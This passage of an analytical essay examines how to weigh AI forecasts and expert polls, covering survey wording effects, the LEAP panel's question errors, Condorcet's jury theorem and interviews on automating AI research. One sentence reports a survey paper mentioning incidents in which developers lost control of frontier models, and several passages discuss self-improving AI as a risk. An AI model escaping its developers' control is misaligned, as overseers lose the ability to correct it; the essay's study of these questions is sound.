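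The largest error was on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey had given forecasters an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but their forecasts would still have been too low with the correct one, about $6.4 billion. Many said they expected revenue to double or triple, which would have taken it to $19 billion at most. By contrast, forecasters overestimated how many Americans would name computers or technological advances as the country's most important problem. They expected 2%, and the figure was about 0.6%.

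People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast faster progress on benchmarks, but their forecasts were about as accurate as everyone else's. As in the tournament, accuracy over a year gave little evidence about whose long-run forecasts were right.

Older assessments are more favourable to forecasters, or at least more mixed. Asterisk's 2023 article *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 32 milestones that 352 AI researchers had forecast in 2016 and concluded that, overall, they had got the pace "just right". Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published an analysis of a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes. It found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Since then, forecasters have continued to underestimate benchmark progress and have begun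 to underestimate revenue as well.

### Who was closest by late 2026

The most recent comparison, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), reviews forecasts from the previous 18 months. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. A reader who expected what they promised within six months to arrive in six to 18 months would have been about right.

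Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, forecast in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters thought that OpenAI and Anthropic would together have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the total passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now.

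The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, about 28 years early, although formal validation could take several years. He also reports that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) had reported a median expert forecast of 60% that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027.

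Tallies like this can exaggerate forecasters' caution. A forecast for 2040 can turn out too slow in 2026, but nobody can show that it was too fast until 2040, so the long-range forecasts that events have already settled will look too cautious however good the forecasters were. This bias matters little for forecasts about the end of 2026, which were nearly due when Todd wrote and were also too low. It matters a lot for the LEAP figure on Millennium problems. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss, and he had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, though he counts his own misses openly.

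### Near-identical questions, different dates

Surveys of AI researchers allow another check besides comparing forecasts with events, because forecasters who hold a definite probability should give the same one however the question is phrased. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and randomly gave them different versions of several questions.

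Some respondents were asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others were asked about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both groups were told to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. But the pooled forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

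The gap was also above 60 years in 2016 and 2022. The first version gives a 50% probability by 2047. The second gives 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116, which implies about 15% by 2047 if the probability rises evenly between those dates. That 35-point difference is about as wide as the gap between the share of tournament experts who agreed about AGI and their median probability, even though neither version used an agreement scale.

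Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. Only the machine intelligence question was asked under the assumption that science continues without major disruption. People asked about full automation first had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then name an occupation they thought would be among the last to go. Having just thought about a job that is very hard to automate, they may well have given a later date for full automation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes the gap look less strange than it is, because it quotes a looser definition of machine intelligence than the one survey respondents saw. Under the looser definition, machines need only match a typical human in most professions.

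The format of the answer also affects the estimate. Half of the respondents gave the probability of a milestone by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The other half gave the years when they thought the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The first method put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away. The 2047 figure combines the two, so it also depends on how analysts process the answers. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) points out that analysts have to fit a continuous curve to each person's few answers and then merge the curves, and both steps take judgment. If half of a panel expects a milestone around 2035 and the other half not before 2150, the merged curve can reach 50% at a date that hardly anyone on the panel would name.

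Wording does not always change answers this much. The same survey asked about human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control in three ways, and the researchers' median answers were all 5% or 10%. In the institute's 2023 survey, lay people's estimates of such risks shifted by a factor of several hundred thousand when the organisers changed the format, so the researchers' consistency is somewhat reassuring. But the medians may be consistent only because people choose 5% or 10% when they mean "small but not negligible".

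### Answers of 50% that mean "don't know"

People say "it's fifty-fifty" when they have no idea, and some of them write 50% for the same reason. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin used this habit to explain the spike at 50% that often appears in answers to open probability questions. Many readers of the invented NATO assessment answered 50% with no range around it, seemingly for the same reason.

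Experts who answer 50% because they have no view distort the average most when the event is unlikely. If 80 of 100 experts give an event 5% and the other 20 answer 50% for this reason, the mean is 14%, nearly three times the informed experts' estimate. The median stays at 5%, and the geometric mean of odds is about 9%.

Fewer respondents answer 50% to mean "I don't know" when they mark a point on a line from 0% to 100% instead of writing a number in a blank. Seeing the whole range prompts them to think of 50% as a quantity halfway between impossible and certain. Some respondents will have no opinion, so the form still needs a "no estimate" box. Organisers can also ask for the lowest and highest plausible values. Someone who has weighed the evidence and settled on 50% might give 40–60%, while someone with no idea should give something closer to 5–95%.

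Without these precautions, a middle answer is hard to interpret. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how likely it was that an argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct, and in both 2022 and 2023 the median answer was "even chance (41–60%)". Some who chose it had presumably weighed the argument and thought it about as likely to be right as wrong, but others may have had no opinion on a subject outside their work.

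### How the first LEAP report misstated its own question

The Forecasting Research Institute designed the LEAP panel so that its forecasts could be scored, and this led to the 23% being mistaken for the probability of rapid progress. It was the predicted share of panelists who would choose "rapid". The first report contained three versions of the question. The main text described the probability of rapid progress, a footnote described the probability that panelists would choose "rapid", and the form asked what percentage of panelists would choose it.

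The best answer to the question on the form also depends on how the institute scores it, as titotal pointed out. Suppose the earlier expert, who thought rapid progress 23% likely, expects 90% of the panel to say "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The institute used squared error, so her best answer is the probability-weighted average of those shares, about 36%. Under absolute error, her best answer would be the more likely share, 20%, which also differs from her own probability of 23%.

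The published figure gives little information about how likely rapid progress is. If an expert answers s, expects a share a of the panel to say "rapid" when progress is rapid, and expects a share b to say so when it isn't, her probability of rapid progress is (s − b)/(a − b). With s at 23%, that probability depends almost entirely on a and b, her expectations of how her colleagues will answer.

| Share she expects to say "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share she expects to say "rapid" if it isn't | Her probability of rapid progress |
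|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 90% | 5% | 21% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

All this assumes she read the question correctly. With its descriptions of the three scenarios, it ran to three and a half pages and did not repeat at the end what people had to estimate. The institute had already dropped another question, on students' use of AI, because too many people had misread it. The report itself mixed up the versions, so titotal thinks many respondents probably did too, and correcting the text cannot show what they had in mind.

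Bouchard, who first spotted the mistake, had two other complaints. The question asked which of three scenarios would match best, but the report left out "best matching", so experts who expected less progress than even the slowest scenario seemed to be forecasting it. The institute quickly accepted this point. Bouchard also complained that the slowest scenario was already ambitious, with household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030. Metaculus forecasters, who tend to expect fast progress, predicted a reliable general household robot in mid-2032. Offering such an ambitious scenario as the slowest option may have pulled every answer upwards.

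The institute's researchers corrected the wording in all three places but defended the design. Ezra Karger, one of the report's lead researchers, used the example of a stubborn man named Bob who will say "rapid" whatever happens. He argued that asking Bob to predict his peers' answers gives researchers a prediction they can reward for accuracy and separates Bob's view from the panel's. titotal replied that one question can't do both. An expert who says that half the panel will choose "rapid" might think rapid progress is 50% likely and trust the panel completely, or might think the panel answers at random. Karger also said that the error did not greatly affect the report's five main findings, and titotal accepted this as fair.

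titotal's remedy is to ask several short questions instead of one long one. The first asks for the probability of slow, moderate and rapid progress, which nobody can score. Others ask how likely each scenario is to be the panel's most common choice, and what share of the panel will agree with the respondent if she turns out to be right. Those can be scored. A workshop organiser could copy this with two questions on a single page.

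### LEAP's figures in 2026

The panel's eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked for probabilities this time. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional from 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Panelists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists.

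| Question | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists | 80% | 80% |
| Year in which this happens, if it does | 2050 | 2047 |
| Year by which AI has a 50% chance of completing eight-hour software tasks four times in five | 2030 | 2028 |
| Longest software task that AI will complete four times in five by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |

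The second row gives 2050 as the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, assuming it arrives this century. The experts put the chance of that at 80%, so the overall chance by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. On the same assumption, they gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, which makes the overall chance about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. It reaches 50% around 2058. These estimates multiply one median by another, so they may not match any single expert's view, but they are much closer to what the panel believes than "AGI by 2050".

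LEAP's result is surprisingly late compared with the 2023 survey's. LEAP's definition leaves out physical work and allows AI to cost five times as much as a person. The AI researchers in the 2023 survey had to imagine machines that do everything better and more cheaply than people, yet they gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. LEAP's later date may partly reflect its requirements for a product on the market and a majority vote, as well as its panel, which includes economists and policy specialists.

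In the same survey, experts placed AI on forecaster Nate Silver's "technological Richter scale", which ranks technologies by their effect on society. On average they gave a 70% chance that by 2040 AI will rank at least as high as electricity, a "technology of the century", and superforecasters gave about 66%. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who had also answered nine months earlier, the average expected level rose by 0.39 for superforecasters and 0.20 for experts. The superforecasters, whom Todd ranks as the most cautious group over the previous 18 months, now expect AI to complete long software tasks earlier than the experts expect.

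Some of these forecasts soon looked out of date. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete tasks three hours and six minutes long. That was nearly the median forecast for the end of the year. Todd had predicted six hours by the end of the year, and in October he thought he was on track.

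### What "calibrated" can mean for one event

Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts. If an expert gives AGI a 40% chance by 2050, that forecast will have a Brier score of 0.36 if AGI arrives by then and 0.16 if it doesn't, and neither outcome would show that 40% was wrong. It takes about 16 independent events to distinguish a forecaster whose 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time from one whose 80% forecasts come true only 60% of the time, and the arrival of AGI is a single event.

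A single outcome can help to choose between two forecasters. The tournament asked whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. If he does affirm it, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which should change hardly anyone's mind.

We can also test long-range forecasts before 2050 by looking at how forecasters revise them. A well-calibrated forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of her next revision. If she expects to raise her 40% to 50% next year whatever happens, she should say 50% now. A long run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that people are reacting too slowly to the evidence. The AI authors' record on this is mixed. Their date for high-level machine intelligence went from 2061 in the 2016 survey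 to 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. Over the same surveys, their date for full automation went from 2136 to 2164 to 2116. They gave later dates in 2023 than in 2016 for 15 of the 18 narrower tasks that all three surveys covered. The LEAP panel has revised its view of AI's impact upwards once. If it does so in each of the next several surveys, readers will have good reason to think that its latest figures are still too low.

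A well-designed question can still produce an unreliable forecast. LEAP's questions can mostly be scored, because they have a definition, a deadline and an agreed way to decide the answer. A forecaster is proven if she has answered many such questions well, on subjects and over periods similar to those being forecast. Superforecasters earned their title largely on geopolitical questions that closed within about a year, and they did worse than the specialists on the tournament's AI questions. The LEAP experts have a short record on AI, and they have tended to underestimate benchmark results and revenue. If the invented workshop had used the rewritten question, about a 90-day run of AI research without human researchers, its organisers could score all 20 attendees in January 2031. Until then, they would have 20 clear probabilities from people whose accuracy on such questions nobody has measured.

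## Deciding how much weight a workshop poll deserves

A forecaster usually has other evidence besides a poll. Suppose another invented panel gave probabilities for the workshop's statement about fully automated AI research by the end of 2030, with a pooled estimate of 20%. The two conversion tables turned the workshop's answers into averages of 37% and 58.5%, roughly the same range as the threshold model's 34–55%. The forecaster has to decide how far to move the 20% estimate in response to the workshop poll.

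### Averaging the two figures

The forecaster can average the log-odds of the poll figure and the outside estimate, with weight w on the poll and 1 − w on the outside estimate. In log-odds, the outside estimate of 20% is −1.39 and the poll figure of 58.5% is 0.34. A weight of 25% on the poll gives 0.75 × (−1.39) + 0.25 × 0.34, or about −0.95, which converts back to 28%.

| Weight on the poll | Poll converted to 37% | Poll converted to 58.5% |
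|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 23% |
| 25% | 24% | 28% |
| 50% | 28% | 37% |

If the poll gets a weight of 10% or 25%, the result stays between 21% and 28%. The gap between the conversions falls from more than 21 points to about four at most, so a forecaster who gives the poll little weight can worry much less about what attendees meant by "agree". At half weight the gap is nearly ten points, so the choice of conversion matters again.

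The poll's weight should depend on the likely errors of the poll and the outside estimate. If the poll's typical error in log-odds is k times the outside estimate's, and the two errors are unrelated, the most accurate average gives the poll a weight of 1/(1 + k²). A poll with three times the error gets 10%, and one with 1.73 times the error gets 25%. The poll's error should be larger because its attendees can misjudge the future just as the panel can, and the forecaster can also misjudge the attendees' agreement threshold and how unusual they were as a group.

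The two errors are probably related, though, because both groups read the same papers and watch the same systems. If r is the correlation between the errors, the best weight becomes

w = (1 − rk)/(1 + k² − 2rk).

With k at 1.73, a correlation of 0.3 between the poll's error and the panel's lowers the poll's weight from 25% to 16%, and a correlation of 0.58 lowers it to zero. We should expect the higher correlation when the attendees know nothing the panel doesn't. Their error is then the panel's error plus the conversion error, so including the poll can only make the estimate worse. The poll therefore deserves weight only if its attendees know something the panel doesn't, however many of them there are.

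### Treating the vote as evidence

A forecaster can also skip the conversion and ask how much more likely this vote would be if the statement were true than if it were false. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by that ratio. Suppose each attendee is right 60% of the time, whether the statement is true or false. Each "agree" then multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each "disagree" divides them by 1.5. Eleven attendees agreed and five disagreed, a margin of six, and the four who ticked "neither" don't change the odds. Starting from even odds, the result is 1.5⁶, or 11.4 to 1, a probability of 92%.

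The same formula appears in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), which stresses that only the margin matters. Under these assumptions, a vote of 6 to 0 and a vote of 106 to 100 are equally strong evidence. This surprises people, who tend to look at the percentage.

The reasoning goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French philosopher and mathematician. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) sets out his jury theorem. Voters choose between two options, one of them correct, and each receives an independent signal that points to the correct option with the same probability p, which is above one half. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty. If p is 60%, the majority is right 65% of the time with three voters, 83% with 21, and 98% with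 101. Condorcet used the result to argue for letting more people take part in decisions. When p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less reliable. If p is 40%, the majority of a group of 21 is right only 17% of the time.

These figures apply before the vote split is known. In an example from *A latent dimension*, 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 94% of the time, but after an 8–6 split the majority has only an 84% chance of being right. A forecaster who knows the split should use the probability for that split.

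### Why a workshop breaks the theorem

The Condorcet Jury Theorem assumes that votes are independent. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) lists deliberation, common sources of information and strategic voting as causes of dependence. Workshop attendees deliberate and share information by design, and one who wants funding for her field may also vote strategically. Krishna Ladha extended the theorem to correlated votes in 1992. According to *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), a review of this work, strong positive correlation can keep the majority's accuracy from approaching certainty, however many people vote.

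A forecaster can roughly correct for correlation by shrinking the vote margin in proportion to the effective number of experts. With a correlation of 0.3, the workshop's 20 attendees count as about three independent experts, so the margin of six shrinks to 0.9. The odds become 1.5^0.9, or 1.44 to 1, and the probability falls from 92% to 59%. A forecaster who starts from the outside panel's 20% instead of even odds would reach 74% by treating the attendees as independent, but only 26% with the correction, which is close to the result from averaging.

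Even the 59% is less certain than it looks, because the correlation doesn't determine how people influence one another. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* points out that different patterns of dependence can have the same correlations but produce majorities of very different accuracy. In one common pattern, people sometimes copy an opinion leader. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, translates models of this kind into ordinary correlations.

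At a workshop, the leader might be the main speaker. Suppose each attendee copies the speaker's view 55% of the time and otherwise votes on her own judgment, and that the speaker, like everyone else, is right 60% of the time. The correlation between any two votes is then 0.55², or 0.3, the same as before. If the speaker argued for the statement, we should expect 82% of attendees to agree when it is true and 73% when it is false. Only 11 of the 16 who took a side agreed, or 69%, which fits the false case better. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives the statement a probability of about 42%, so the clear majority in favour is mild evidence against it.

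That 42% is a poor basis for a forecast because it depends on the exact strength of the speaker's influence. But the example shows how little a forecaster can learn from an 11–5 vote without knowing how the attendees came to agree. The 60% accuracy assumed for each attendee is also a guess. If each were right 55% of the time, the independent calculation would give 77%, and at 70% it would give more than 99%. Even a correct average accuracy can mislead. *More, better or different?* (2024) cites a theorem by Wassily Hoeffding that finds the best possible jury for any given average accuracy. For example, if 12 of 20 attendees are always right and the other eight are always wrong, the average accuracy is 60% but the majority is always right.

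Averaging is therefore the safer default, because its result always lies between the forecaster's two starting figures. The vote calculation can push the estimate past both, based on an accuracy that nobody has measured. It is more useful as a check on impressions, since most people who hear that experts favoured something by eleven to five would probably guess closer to the 92% than to the 59%.

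### What should raise the weight

The best reason to give the poll more weight is that attendees know things the outside panel could not have known. Staff at AI companies work with systems months before the public sees them. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says company leaders have the best view of the next generation of systems and have been among the most accurate about recent progress. It also says that these leaders have been too optimistic, that believers in AI are more likely to end up in such jobs, and that hype helps companies raise money. To make private knowledge easier to weigh, an organiser can ask on the form, "Does your answer rest on results that are not public?" If six of the eleven who agreed say yes, and few of the others do, the forecaster has a reason to go well above 25%. If nobody says yes, the attendees are probably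 working from the same evidence as the panel.

An outdated outside estimate also raises the poll's weight. If a year of rapid progress has made the outside panel's typical error 50% larger, a poll that deserved 25% of the weight now deserves 43%. AI estimates can become outdated in weeks. The length of software task that AI could reliably complete doubled while the Forecasting Research Institute was running its spring 2026 survey. Polls become outdated too. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the Institute for Security and Technology's report on its survey of national security leaders, mentions incidents in which developers lost control of frontier models. All of them happened after the survey closed, and the lead author is sure they would have influenced the results. The weight should therefore depend on which group answered later and whether it had seen the news.

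A change between two polls of the same people is more informative than either poll alone, because much of what makes each poll's level unreliable cancels out. Suppose the workshop's 20 attendees meet again a year later and 15 agree instead of 11. The threshold model's median rises from 55% to 73% with thresholds of 50% and 85%, and from 34% to 53% with thresholds of 30% and 70%. The two estimates still differ by about 20 points, but the odds multiply by about 2.2 or 2.3 in both cases. If the outside panel's 20% dates from the time of the first poll, applying the whole change would raise it to 36%, and applying half of it in log-odds would raise it to 27%. Half is more sensible because the change rests on four people.

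This works only if the same people return, use "agree" as they did before, and are about as divided as they were. When the Forecasting Research Institute repeated its question about AI's impact by 2040, 74% of those who answered both times stayed within one point of their earlier forecast on the ten-point scale, 15% raised it by more, and 11% lowered it by more. The average rise therefore combined movements in both directions, which comparing headcounts from two different groups would not have shown.

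When there are no elicited probabilities and nobody can ask the attendees for theirs, the forecaster has to start from a base rate or a personal guess, which may be no better than the poll. Someone who starts from 10% and gives the workshop half the weight would reach 20% with the lower conversion and 28% with the higher one, which is a reasonable place to begin.

### What should lower it

If the statement is vague, some attendees were answering a different question, and the forecaster can't tell which ones. Even a low weight can then be too high, because the poll may measure something else. If half the room might have pictured AI doing most research tasks under supervision, the poll should get close to zero weight in a forecast of full automation, however good the attendees are.

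Selective attendance is easier to deal with, because the forecaster can correct for it by dividing the odds of agreement by how many times as likely supporters were as opponents to attend. After that, she should reduce the poll's weight for selection only to the extent that she is unsure of the correction. The vote calculation accounts for selection through the expected rates of agreement. If the guests were so enthusiastic that 80% would agree when the statement is true and 65% when it is false, an 11–5 vote in favour would lower a 50% probability to 37%, even if the voters were fully independent.

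Discussion before a vote may make each vote more accurate, because people learn from one another, but it also makes the votes more alike. Suppose that before the talks attendees are right 60% of the time and their votes are equivalent to those of seven independent people. Afterwards they are right 65% of the time, but their votes are equivalent to those of only three. Starting from even odds, the 11–5 vote would give a probability of 70% if taken before the talks and 64% if taken after them, so the later vote would be weaker evidence even though the voters were better informed.

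### The case for ignoring polls altogether

Some researchers would give such polls almost no weight. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, an article about AI Impacts' 2023 survey, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, doubted that most respondents carry out "a careful risk analysis". The AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell said in the same article that she ignored her invitation. She suspects that such surveys attract people with fewer emails to answer or a stronger wish to be heard, who tend to be more junior. Both were talking about a survey that asked for dates and probabilities, and ticking "agree" takes even less thought.

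These are good reasons for a low weight, but a weight of zero needs a stronger case. Suppose the poll is either worthless, in which case the true chance is 20%, or exactly right at 58.5%. A forecaster who gives it a weight of 25% moves to 28%. This worsens her expected Brier score by 0.006 if the poll is worthless and improves it by 0.054 if the poll is right, so she should move if she thinks the poll has more than about a 10% chance of being right. With a weight of 10%, the break-even chance is about 4%. In practice there are more than two possibilities, but a small move towards a doubtful source does little harm to the expected score, because the penalty grows with the square of the error.

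Double counting is a harder objection to answer. If the outside panel's members had read the workshop's published results before they gave their 20% estimate, that estimate already reflects the poll, and adding the poll again counts the same opinions twice. The same is true if they had only heard the arguments that persuaded the workshop. A poll that is older than the outside estimate and rests on public evidence should therefore get no weight.

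### The case against precise numbers

The opposite complaint is that a stated probability looks more informative than "agree" but isn't. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave dates 17 years apart depending on whether the form asked for years or for probabilities, so an expert's "20%" may be a vague feeling with a number attached. *Shrinking AGI timelines* treats those researchers' specific figures with scepticism for similar reasons, and concludes from the survey only that a significant fraction of the field saw something like AGI as a realistic near-term possibility. It argues that if 30% of experts said your plane was going to explode and 70% said it wasn't, you wouldn't take their disagreement as a reason to board.

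The aeroplane argument is right about that decision. If the 30% each think an explosion at least 50% likely, the average probability is at least 15%, and nobody should fly at 15%, or even at 1%. A rough headcount is enough when almost any plausible probability leads to the same choice, but not when the choice changes somewhere between 15% and 65%, the range of averages that a 30% share allows. Governments deciding how much to spend on preparing for automated research are often in this position.

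The vagueness of stated numbers does not favour agreement scales either. Researchers know that the answers shift by 17 years because they could compare the numbers. An expert who ticks "agree" may be just as unsure, but the form does not record it. The better response to false precision is to ask the question in two formats and publish both results. If an outside estimate changes a lot with the format, its typical error is larger, so a forecaster who averages it with the poll should give the poll more weight.

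### Two recent polls on automating AI research

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. This is a recommendation, so it goes no further than the first step of the procedure. A researcher who thinks a catastrophe 5% likely might want a slowdown, and one who thinks it 40% likely might oppose a slowdown because she expects less careful developers to carry on. The survey should not change anyone's probability that AI will automate AI research, but it is directly relevant to forecasting how much support a proposal to slow down would find among researchers.

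The second candidate is closer to the workshop's subject. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The main finding was that 20 of the 25 identified automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

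Reading 20 of 25 as an 80% probability would be a mistake, because the interviewers asked how worried people were about automated AI research compared with other AI risks. The answers rank risks and don't include an event, a date or a probability. Field and colleagues also report that 16 transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth, so at least 11 of the 25 people (20 + 16 − 25) must have both ranked the risk among the worst and voiced such doubts. These views are consistent. In 18 transcripts, people describe automated research as something that would make every other AI risk worse, and a person can put such a risk at the top of their list while giving it a modest probability.

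Selection and counting add further problems. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and 25 took part, so the share of those invited who would rank the risk this highly could be anywhere from 11% to 97%, depending on the views of the rest. They found seven participants by searching for papers with phrases such as "intelligence explosion", eight through related conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts and recommendations. They also asked participants to suggest people who disagreed with them, which should have helped. Anthropic's model Claude classified each transcript for the charts that sort participants by opinion, and Field alone developed the themes, so nobody measured whether a second reader would have agreed. The counts are also sometimes inconsistent. In the summary, 17 of 25 participants expected companies to reserve such systems increasingly for internal use,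 but in the detailed results it was half of the 20 who gave a clear answer.

Field and colleagues wanted to learn why people expect what they do, and make no claim about a consensus among AI researchers. The interviews are much better for explaining expectations than for establishing consensus. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while academics more often expected to need conceptual breakthroughs. Participants explained the difference in several ways. A researcher who had left a leading company cited "first-person experience of how fast things have gone", company researchers said that believers leave universities for the companies, and an academic described criticism as part of university culture. A forecaster can't tell from these interviews how much of the gap comes from private knowledge and how much from selection.

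Forecasters were giving probabilities on the same subject at the time. In a pilot study published in August 2025, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters to suppose that AI matches top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027, and to give the probability that the rate of AI progress would more than triple as a result. The interviewees could have answered the same question in a minute, and a number would have made their reasons far easier to weigh.

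The interviews can still be set beside elicited estimates of related events, provided each carries its date.

| Who gave the estimate | When | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, median | October 2023 | AI can do the job of an AI researcher | 5% by 2033, 10% by 2043 |
| Metaculus forecasters, average | February 2026 | AGI, including some robotic skills | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
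| LEAP experts, from medians | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | about 20% by 2039 |

*Shrinking AGI timelines* reports the first two rows. The estimates differ widely, partly because the events differ and partly because the oldest estimate predates two and a half years of progress. A majority of 20 out of 25 is compatible with every row, so it can't help a forecaster choose among them. Suppose, generously, that such a majority would be 90% likely if full automation were coming by 2030 and 75% likely if it weren't. Bayes' rule would multiply the odds by 1.2 and move the invented panel's 20% to 23%. Even that change is too large for an estimate from 2026, because the forecasters had months of later evidence and could have heard everything the interviewees said in public, so the interviews shouldn't change a current forecast.

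Newer evidence from inside the companies deserves more attention. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". Signatures are an even cruder measure than an agreement scale because nobody knows how many employees read the statement and declined to sign. "Could be close" also gives no date, and people may have signed mainly to support the statement's request that the US government back international work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development. But the signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, and they are describing their own employers' beliefs, which outsiders can't observe. Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, likewise reports that companies increasingly treat AI research as a top priority for their models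 and often claim in public to be on track.

The statement appeared after the last LEAP survey in the table. By November, Croxton (2026) was reporting in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. "Might" and "as soon as" can't be averaged with numerical estimates, but they are a good reason to treat the spring estimates as out of date, to give recent insiders more than the 10–25% weight used for the workshop, and above all to ask the panel again.

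The interviews contain a few forecasts that anyone can check. One company researcher planned on the assumption that the length of software tasks AI completes with 50% success doubles every four months, and thought that about five more doublings would bring it to 40 hours. At that rate, it would reach 40 hours in spring 2027, counting from the interviews.
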